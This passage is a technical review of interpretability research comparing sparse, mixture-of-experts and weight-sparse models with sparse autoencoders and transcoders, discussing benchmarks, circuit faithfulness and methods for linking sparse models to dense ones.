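*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) came closer. MoE-X is a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer has eight blocks of neurons, called experts, and runs two of them per token. This is mathematically equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which the neurons of the other six experts are set to zero. The top-k selection therefore applies to experts, and a ReLU silences most neurons within the chosen two. The routing also favours experts likely to have few active neurons, as estimated from the mean and spread of each expert's weights. In the chess version, about 166 of a layer's 16,384 neurons (1%) fire on a token, compared with about 313 under an ordinary rule for choosing experts.

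Neurons in models trained on chess games can be scored without a language model as judge. The models read games as text and predict the next character, and the moves so far determine where every piece stands. Each position can therefore be described by 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each property, Yang and his co-authors found the neuron and threshold that detected it best and computed the F1 score, which is high only if the neuron detects most cases and gives few false alarms. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. A second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the whole position can be recovered from neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire.

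| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | not given | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | not given | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, so model quality explains little of the difference in scores, but training time explains some of it. MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, so the dense model with extra training is the fairer baseline. MoE-X still reconstructs the board much better than that baseline, but the version trained from scratch does slightly worse. SoLU, Anthropic's earlier design, scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures, although human raters had found its neurons easier to read.

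Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X also beats a dense model with an SAE when both have the same total number of parameters. But an SAE with 4,096 latents, fitted to the residual stream of a dense chess model, reached a coverage of 0.45, above the 0.428 for MoE-X in the table. The claim presumably depends on a larger MoE-X or on the board reconstruction score.

A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer and no SAE reached a coverage of 0.53. But coverage uses the best unit for each property, so a layer with twice as many units has an advantage. The paper describes this model as similar in size to the narrower model plus its SAE, but that seems to understate the difference. The wide model's layers have about 75 million weights, while the narrow model's layers have 25 million and an SAE for one layer adds 4 million.

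The same team also put a plain top-k layer into dense chess models of several sizes. Sparsity usually raised coverage, especially in the larger models, but the sparsest models didn't always score highest. The effect also varied across their experiments, since a dense model with ReLU had lower coverage (0.312) than one with the smoother activation function GELU (0.356).

The claim to surpass SAEs on ordinary text is weaker. For this test, the team trained its own versions of GPT-2 and MoE-X on the same web text. The perplexities on a separate collection, OpenWebText, were:

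| Model | Active parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 22.83 |
| GPT-2 small, run on SAE reconstructions | | 31.60 |
| MoE-X small | 180 million | 19.42 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354 million | 17.19 |
| MoE-X medium | 555 million | 14.78 |

A language model scored 1,000 random units from each system by detection, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The neurons of MoE-X small matched the SAE latents of GPT-2 small, and those of MoE-X medium surpassed them. The medium model's advantage may come from its size, so the right comparison would have been an SAE on GPT-2 medium. The comparison between the small models is the closest to a fair test of the two routes on ordinary text, but MoE-X small's loss is 0.16 lower than GPT-2 small's, so even these models aren't loss-matched.

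### Recovering neurons that are already known

Interpretability scores can't show whether a method has found the units that a model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues know these units in their story model, because each MLP layer's output is a sum of eight value vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. They fitted an SAE and a transcoder to the middle layer to see whether either would find those vectors. Both were trained to reproduce the layer's output, using 8,192 latents with eight active at a time to match the layer.

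The recovery score is the highest cosine similarity between each true vector and any latent's direction, averaged over all the true vectors. A perfect method scores 1. With 8,192 latents pointing in random directions in this 256-dimensional space, the score would be about 0.24, because at least one latent would point partly in the direction of each true vector by chance.

The SAE's decoder scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, or about 62 and 45 degrees as angles. Neither is close to a match, but the transcoder is much closer. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output well despite its low score. Its normalised error was only 0.038, so it accounted for 96% of the variance with directions that were mostly wrong. The transcoder's error was 0.010, and its input weights had an average similarity of 0.564 to the patterns that make the true neurons fire.

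The transcoder kept its lead when the team changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them. One of these variants, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. This encourages the smallest group to represent general features.

| Variant | Recovery, SAE | Recovery, transcoder | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder |
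|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.036 |

Each figure is an average over three random seeds, and the seeds barely changed the recovery scores.

This result is damaging for SAEs because the test conditions seem to favour them. SAEs are designed for activation vectors that are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and the vectors in this test were constructed that way. The SAE had as many latents as the list had directions, so its decoder could have reproduced the list exactly. It also received the vector it had to reconstruct as input, whereas the transcoder had to learn how the layer turns inputs into outputs.

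However, an SAE with room for the right decoder may still be unable to use it. Its encoder must identify the eight neurons that fired from the sum of their value vectors alone, and 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions overlap. Suppose the value vectors point in random directions and all eight active neurons fire with strength 1. The inner product of the sum with each value vector is then about 1 for an active neuron, plus or minus 0.17. For an inactive neuron it is usually near zero, but the highest of the 8,184 is about 0.68. The eight active neurons would mostly still have the highest inner products, but an inactive neuron could easily score above an active one firing at half strength. A trained encoder may do better than this simple readout, but it is subject to the same overlap.

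The transcoder avoids this problem because it receives the layer's input, and applying the layer's own weights to that input selects exactly the right eight neurons. With eight active latents, the transcoder has almost the same formula as the layer it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues reply that it also performs better when its selection rule differs from the layer's. This only weakens the objection, because every variant still multiplies the input by a matrix, selects a few numbers and multiplies by another matrix.

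The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct a layer well and still miss the units that produced its output. It covers only one layer of a very small model, and it can't show how often this happens in dense models. A dense model may have no list of vectors from which it uses only eight at a time. If so, there is no correct set of directions for the SAE to miss, and its latents would be one of several possible descriptions. Researchers would then have to judge them by how well they predict the model's behaviour.

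### Synthetic features

Researchers don't know which features a dense model contains, but they can test SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), before three of the six introduced the Sparse Transformer. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

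When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, but explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, the most common features fired on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. The TopK SAE then recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance.

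These percentages count rare and common features equally. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, and under the paper's distribution, the most frequent 9% account for about 59% of all firings and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. The TopK SAE therefore recovered most of the features active in a typical sample, though it would not help a researcher looking for a rare one. The other three recovered far less, even when features are weighted by how often they fire.

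The synthetic features fired independently of one another, unlike features of real text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. Some features tend to occur together. Most features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can fire only if the general one, "dog", does. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

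None of the SAE designs tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best latents, judged by both their directions and how accurately they detected their features. Another design chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features, apparently by fitting the accidental overlap between directions. A more powerful encoder can therefore make reconstruction error a worse guide to the quality of the latents.

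Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when activations really are sums of sparse features is unlikely to work on a language model. This is plausible but not certain, because the benchmark's directions are close to random, whereas a model can learn directions that reduce interference between features that often occur together. Real activations could be easier for an SAE in that respect. The benchmark reproduces several patterns known from SAEs on language models, including Matryoshka's good latents and poor reconstruction, which is some evidence that its results carry over.

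The two papers disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark with 20 active latents, TopK had the highest average similarity to the true features (0.64), followed by JumpReLU (0.44) and BatchTopK (0.32). Matryoshka, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank first, came last at 0.31. The order was the same with 100 active latents. Korznikov's team kept the training settings from its own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used settings chosen for the benchmark, and the two teams also matched latents to features differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train a plain TopK SAE, so the strong result for TopK comes from one team. Paulo and Belrose had also found TopK latents less reproducible across random seeds than ReLU ones.

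### What a partly random SAE can score

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when part of it stays random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B in three restricted forms. In the first, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they also trained the decoder, but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. In the third, they froze the encoder at its random starting values and trained only each latent's threshold and decoder direction.

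They compared these with ordinary SAEs on several standard measures. One was an editing test that replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still report that its people speak French. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs, were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
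|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one whose decoder was kept near random scored 0.88. The paper concludes that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, so these measures can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found real features.

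The paper's own significance tests favour the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference. The closest baseline also varies by measure. The SAE with its decoder kept near random does well on editing, but the one with a fully random decoder is closest on probing.

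The baseline that does best overall is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can take the rest of its length from any perpendicular direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with almost any feature. A latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly, and the ordinary SAE in the story model averaged a similarity of only 0.465. The paper's calculation that a restricted latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature is correct, but it only covers exact matches. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3, lowers the variance explained to 0.69. The editing score only falls from 0.73 to 0.68, so the paper's reasons for doubting that test still apply.

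Automated interpretability scores depend more on which part of the SAE is random. The score is based on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines train the encoder freely. A latent in those two can therefore learn to fire on one recognisable kind of text even if its decoder direction is nearly random. In the baseline with a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This suggests that training makes latents easier to describe, and that a high score is weak evidence that the decoder direction is right.

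With GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both, the SAE latents on Gemma scored slightly higher than the story model's top-k neurons (0.866), but so did the latents with nearly random decoder directions. The models, texts and numbers of test examples also differed. The story model's score is better supported by its baselines, since the loss-matched dense neurons scored far lower. But the story model's results don't include a score for a top-k model with random, frozen input weights, which would show how much of the 0.866 comes from sparse selection alone.

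Further controls would make such comparisons easier to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoder directions on synthetic data, along with an "oracle" that returns the true features. A useful measure should rank the oracle far above the random and shuffled SAEs.

### The unmodified neurons of dense models

Both routes assume that a dense model's own neurons are too polysemantic to work with. Arora and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the top-ranked ones, and set all others to their average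 activation.

Earlier studies found much smaller circuits with SAE latents than with neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of baseline. As neurons, those studies used the individual entries of the MLP layer's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, whereas the output's entries, like those of a dense residual stream, have no special status.

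The SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits until the team also changed how it estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the model's sensitivity to a unit over several steps between two inputs. It is noisy in deep models, and each estimate in this study took ten backward passes. The replacement treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear around one input and needs only one pass. The researchers used this approximation only to choose the units, then tested the resulting circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons now reproduced the preference almost completely, and the model lost nearly all of it without them. SAE latents for the MLP outputs no longer had a clear advantage. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

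Circuits of neurons are also more faithful to the model because they have no reconstruction error. In the SAE circuits, Arora and colleagues let the error count as a unit, which keeps the circuit accurate but leaves part of it unexplained. Neurons can also be used without training an SAE or a new model. The researchers also traced a question that requires two steps, finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for each step and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

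The neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, HTML and Korean text could work well in a circuit for verb agreement, because test sentences about parents and athletes contain neither HTML nor Korean. Its other meanings would matter to someone who wanted to monitor that neuron across all text, or to switch it off without side effects. These circuits are therefore compatible with Jermyn's blinded ratings of the one-layer model, in which the median neuron was uninterpretable. The results weaken the case for using either route to explain one narrow behaviour, since a dense model's own neurons may be enough. They don't settle which route is better for finding units that keep the same meaning everywhere.

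## Experiments that link sparse models to dense ones

A researcher who understands every neuron in a redesigned model has learnt about the dense model in use only if the two models compute their outputs in similar ways. Equal losses don't establish this, because loss is an average over many tokens. If one model has losses of 0.2 and 1.8 on two tokens and the other has losses of 1.8 and 0.2, their average losses are equal even though they have learnt different things.

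Models can give identical answers but reach them by different steps. When asked for the capital of the state that contains a certain city, one model may first find the state and then its capital, as in the circuit that Arora and colleagues traced. Another may have memorised a direct link from each city to the capital. Editing the model's representation of the state would change the answer only in the first case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar difference between a toy model with known circuits and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to several later layers. The transcoders matched the toy model's behaviour but replaced its multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits.

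Better evidence of a link would be that both models fail on the same unusual inputs, or that one can continue a computation from the other's intermediate activations. Researchers have tested for both, though mainly in models with sparse weights and only mildly sparse activations.

### Sparse connections instead of sparse activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. A top-k rule also keeps only 1 in 4 activations. By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues' main story model has about 1 in 1,000 MLP neurons active on each token and no limit on the weights.

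Activation sparsity limits how often a neuron fires, but the neuron can still read from every entry of the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to know why it fired may have to check hundreds of connections. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that units interact sparsely. Some activation sparsity still helped in the OpenAI models, but too much worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size.

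Training starts with a dense model. After every step, the procedure keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer entries as the first half of training progresses. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, and they were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. A table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone stays dense, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

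Gao and his co-authors then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. They did this by training an on-off switch for every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation. They measured the circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

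Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Counting edges favours the sparse model, because ten residual entries feeding ten neurons make 100 edges in a dense matrix, whether or not they all matter. Still, fewer edges mean less for a researcher to inspect. Freezing the circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the model depends on the circuit's nodes.

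The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to other nodes in the whole model, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Only some nodes have one meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

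Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense matrices and about 60 trillion in its other units, and the dense units cannot skip zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Making the models wider improved performance and made the circuits smaller, but the team has not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the results do not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

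### Do the circuits describe even the sparse model?

Knowing a sparse model's exact weights doesn't guarantee a correct account of how it works, because the search that finds the circuit can go wrong. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and repeated the search, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than dense models on two of his three tasks. On the third, only some did, and the advantage was smaller. The smaller circuits are therefore not just a result of counting edges.

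However, the circuits often misdescribed the model. In one task, the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about ten nodes was enough to do this. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model would not have learnt this rule in training, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. Freezing most of a network changes what the remaining nodes do, and with thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can assemble a mechanism that the intact model never uses.

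Another test used sentences with two people, in which the correct pronoun depends on the first. The search used only sentences where the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the gender opposite to the second person's. When Drori tested the circuits on sentences with two people of the same gender, many gave the correct pronoun almost no probability. The intact model gave it 81% on average, so it must have been using the first person's gender. Repeating the search with another random seed could produce a circuit that failed where the previous one had succeeded.

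Drori set the unused nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that using the averages would have been more faithful. His results are therefore less direct evidence against OpenAI's circuits than against his own. They are also relevant to the 12-neuron circuits in the top-k story model, which Korznikov and colleagues found by zeroing all the other neurons. Part of the problem in Drori's models came from the final normalisation layer, which amplified the weak signal left after most nodes were zeroed. The circuits became much larger when he held the amplification at its original level.

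Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. Two later papers take up related problems. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models that predict steps in mathematical proofs and have up to 90% of their weights set to zero. It treats the level of sparsity as one of the factors that can change a claim about circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines whether single weights have a role that can be described across all the training text, since a component may do one thing in a chosen task and something else elsewhere.

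### The bracket circuit and the attack on dense models

A circuit is more credible if it predicts how the intact model will behave on inputs not used to find it. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction for a task where the model must close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another.

The sparse model solves this in three steps. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to a few entries of the residual stream, which act as a bracket detector. An attention head in the third layer then averages the detector's output over the text so far by giving nearly equal weight to every token. Finally, a head in the fifth layer promotes the double bracket if this average exceeds a threshold. The entry that holds the average has different meanings at different strengths, much like one of the neurons that Chen and Olah described.

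Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model can be expected to close it with one bracket instead of two. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a ten-token flat list can be expected to cause the opposite error, with the model closing the list with two brackets instead of one.

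Both attacks worked on the sparse model. In long lists, the unpruned model's errors varied with the strength of the entry that stores the average, as expected from the circuit. The researchers could use the circuit to predict where the model would fail before they looked, which is much stronger support for the circuit than a low loss on the original task.

The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness isn't specific to sparse models, which seems right. It also makes it unlikely that the dense models keep an exact count of open brackets, since an exact count wouldn't depend on the length of the list. But it doesn't show that they take an average. They might instead fail because a head's attention fades with distance and no longer picks up the first bracket in a long list, or because they saw few long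 nested lists in training. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would have to find a quantity in the dense model that falls as the list grows, and then correct the errors by restoring it.

The paper also compares losses token by token. Tokens that are hard for sparse models are mostly hard for dense ones too, and the correlation is about as strong as between dense models trained from different random seeds. This rules out the simple case in which sparse and dense models have equal average losses but different abilities. However, the comparison measures only behaviour, and some tokens are hard for any model because the preceding text doesn't determine them.

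### Bridges

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match its computation. They connected the two models at the same depth with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

The encoder multiplies the dense activation vector by a matrix and keeps only the k values with the largest absolute value. The decoder only multiplies by a matrix. This is nearly the design of a top-k SAE, except that the latents are the activations of another language model, which must use them to predict text through a small number of connections.

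Training combines four aims. The first is for the sparse model to predict the next token. The second is for the encoder's output to match the sparse model's activations and the decoder's output to match the dense model's. The other two involve mixed forward passes. In one, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. In both cases, training brings the final predictions closer to the dense model's by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

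The mixed passes constrain the sparse model much more than matching losses would. A sparse model that did all its computation in the first layer could have the same loss as the dense one, but the dense model could not continue properly from its activations. If every mixed pass matched perfectly, each sparse layer would have to perform much the same function as the dense layer at the same depth, though it could do so in a different way, since different sets of neurons can produce the same output. Training also uses only passes with a single switch between models. Two four-layer models have eight places to switch and 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense layers, of which training covers about 16.

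The results so far come from two edits to a small four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers chose an entry in the sparse model that stores the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that began with a double mark, calculated how the entry would differ if the mark had been single, and used the bridge to convert this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they used another sparse model and an entry that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as those that begin with "while". Making the corresponding change to the dense model's activations on a line ending in "return True" made it more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first edit.

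Both edits show that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that has roughly the expected effect on its output. An SAE latent might have supplied such a direction too. A bridged model could also explain how the dense model computes the quotation type, but the edits don't test that explanation. The dense model may store the same information as the sparse model but compute it differently. Gao and his co-authors call these results preliminary. They suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal.

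*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factors the weight matrices of a pretrained dense model into units that each have few incoming and outgoing connections, then extracts circuits from those units. This avoids having to train a second language model and show that it resembles the first.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

The superposition hypothesis treats a dense layer as a compressed version of a much wider sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether such compression produces polysemantic neurons. They distilled the middle MLP layer of their main story model, which has 8,192 neurons with 8 active at a time, into a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, training it to reproduce the sparse layer's output from the same input. The dense layer had no top-k limit, and training minimised only the squared error of its output. The dense layer's normalised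 error was 0.078, so it captured about 92% of the variance.

They then measured which neurons in the two layers are active together. For each dense neuron, they averaged the activation of every sparse neuron over the tokens on which the dense one fires, then divided these averages by their sum. About 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of the total for each dense neuron. In the other direction, about 20 dense neurons account for 80% of the total for each sparse neuron.

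The difference between 150 and 20 mostly follows from the widths of the two layers, although the paper treats it as a sign of superposition. Each number is about 2% of the neurons available. The concentration is more informative, because a sparse neuron's activity could have been spread over the whole dense layer, and a random baseline did not show the same structure.

A dense neuron with a single meaning could draw most of its mass from dozens of sparse neurons, so the figure of 150 is not a count of a dense neuron's meanings. For example, if a dense neuron fired exactly when a particular sparse neuron did, seven other sparse neurons would also be active on each of those tokens. If all eight fired equally strongly, that sparse neuron would account for only an eighth of the mass, and the rest would go to whichever others happened to fire alongside it.

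A single example is better evidence that the dense neurons are polysemantic. The four sparse neurons that most influence one dense neuron have nothing obvious in common. They respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promote body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time.

The weights provide evidence independent of which neurons fire together. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and his co-authors averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons in proportion to each one's share of the dense neuron's mass. This average had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A dense neuron is therefore partly a blend of the sparse neurons it replaces, though a cosine of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of a vector's squared length.

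They also found that sparse neurons that often fire together are represented by more similar sets of dense neurons. Some of this similarity comes from the measure, which uses the dense layer's average activity on the tokens where a sparse neuron fires. Two sparse neurons that fire on the same tokens therefore get the same average, however the dense layer represents them.

The experiment supports the superposition account by showing that compressing a sparse layer is enough to produce polysemantic neurons in a model of real text. It doesn't show that ordinary dense models became polysemantic in this way. The dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, whereas an ordinary model learns from text and may never contain anything equivalent to 8,192 separate features. The dense layer was also trained only on squared error, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of cross-entropy loss, which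 Bricken and colleagues consider a separate cause of polysemanticity.

The released story models would allow a more direct test. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model also has 1,024 neurons per layer, and it learnt from the same stories without being trained to copy a sparse layer. If its neurons were similar blends of the sparse model's neurons, that would be evidence that the two models use the same features.

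### Changing a trained model slightly

A sparse model trained from scratch may learn something different from what a dense model learns. Some researchers instead start with a trained dense model and change it just enough to work with sparse units. The changed model is probably closer to the original, though still different from it.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a bottleneck into every layer of a pretrained transformer. Each bottleneck has a list of vectors called codes, and it replaces the incoming activation vector with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Unlike an SAE latent, a code is either on or off, so it cannot carry different meanings at different strengths, as some neurons do. They then trained the whole model further on next-token prediction, with a second loss term that keeps the codes close to the activations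 they replace.

The cost in a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles depends on where the codebooks go and how many codes are active:

| Model | Codebooks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | none | 2.41 |
| 410 million parameters | attention, k = 64 | 2.55 |
| 410 million parameters | MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 | 2.57 |
| 410 million parameters | attention, k = 8 | 2.74 |
| 410 million parameters | MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 |
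| 160 million parameters | none | 2.72 |

Tamkin and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest. For their interpretability work on this model they used attention codebooks with k = 8, which raise the loss by 0.33 and perplexity by nearly 40%. The resulting model predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

A small rise in average loss can also hide more serious damage. In a separate experiment, small transformers learnt sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which can be followed by only ten others. Codebooks with one active code raised the loss from 1.18 to 1.27, but the share of valid moves in generated sequences fell from 97% to 64%. Codes that stood for particular states identified them with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best neurons, and swapping one state's codes for another's changed the predictions to match.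 The codes therefore explain the altered model well, but that model is clearly worse at the task than the original.

The codes also affect what the language models write. When Tamkin and colleagues switched on the codes for football in the Wikipedia model, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. When they trained the codes with the language model frozen, as one would with an SAE, performance was significantly worse. Much of the codebooks' success must therefore come from the model adapting to them, and an explanation in terms of codes applies to the adapted model.

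Training the SAE first allows a smaller change to the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a trained SAE into a language model so that later layers received only its reconstructions, and then adjusted the model around it. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product AB of two narrow matrices. This limits the change to a few directions, and the new matrices amounted to at most 3% of the model's parameters. They trained the model with the SAE to match the original model's predictions, in most cases using only 15 million tokens.

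For SAEs on Gemma 2 models, adaptation closed 30–55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the same model running on reconstructions. The effect was much larger with several SAEs in place at once, where errors compound from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. With seven, the model was unusable before adaptation, and its perplexity fell from about 2,500 to 16. This could help researchers trace circuits from one SAE's latents to the next without treating the reconstruction errors as unexplained units.

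Accuracy on MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions from many subjects, recovered less:

| Model | Original | With SAE | Adapted, with SAE | Adapted, SAE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Adaptation regained only a quarter to a third of the accuracy lost to the SAE. It did not make the latents easier to interpret, with an automated score of 0.832 before adaptation and 0.830 after.

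Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted model had found a different way to reach the same predictions. Its activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been without adaptation. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. That layer may learn to correct the SAE's typical mistakes. If so, a circuit traced through it would include a correction that the original model never needed.

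The paper acknowledges that changing the model might be unacceptable for some applications. How much this matters depends on whether people run the adapted model with the SAE in place. If they do, the SAE works like a built-in top-k layer, but some performance is still lost. If they remove the SAE to regain that performance, the latents again leave out part of what the model computes with.

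## What interpretability researchers chose, and the reasons they gave

Researchers considered both routes from the start. *Toy Models of Superposition* set out three strategies for dealing with superposition: training a model that has none, searching for the feature directions of an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. A combined approach might change a model just enough to make the search easier, as the codebook models later did. Researchers' choices after 2022 are easy to trace, but their reasons are harder to establish because they published only some of them, and the rest must be inferred.

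### Anthropic's decision in 2023

Anthropic first tried to change the model. It had already published SoLU, and Elhage and colleagues tried another method in *Toy Models*. In a toy model without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first feature's output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first feature affects that output. With superposition, the weights become something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can move the output by making small changes to many other features at once. With 100 other features and ε = 0.1, an attack of a given size moves the output about 1.4 times as far as with ε = 0. In the paper's experiments, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

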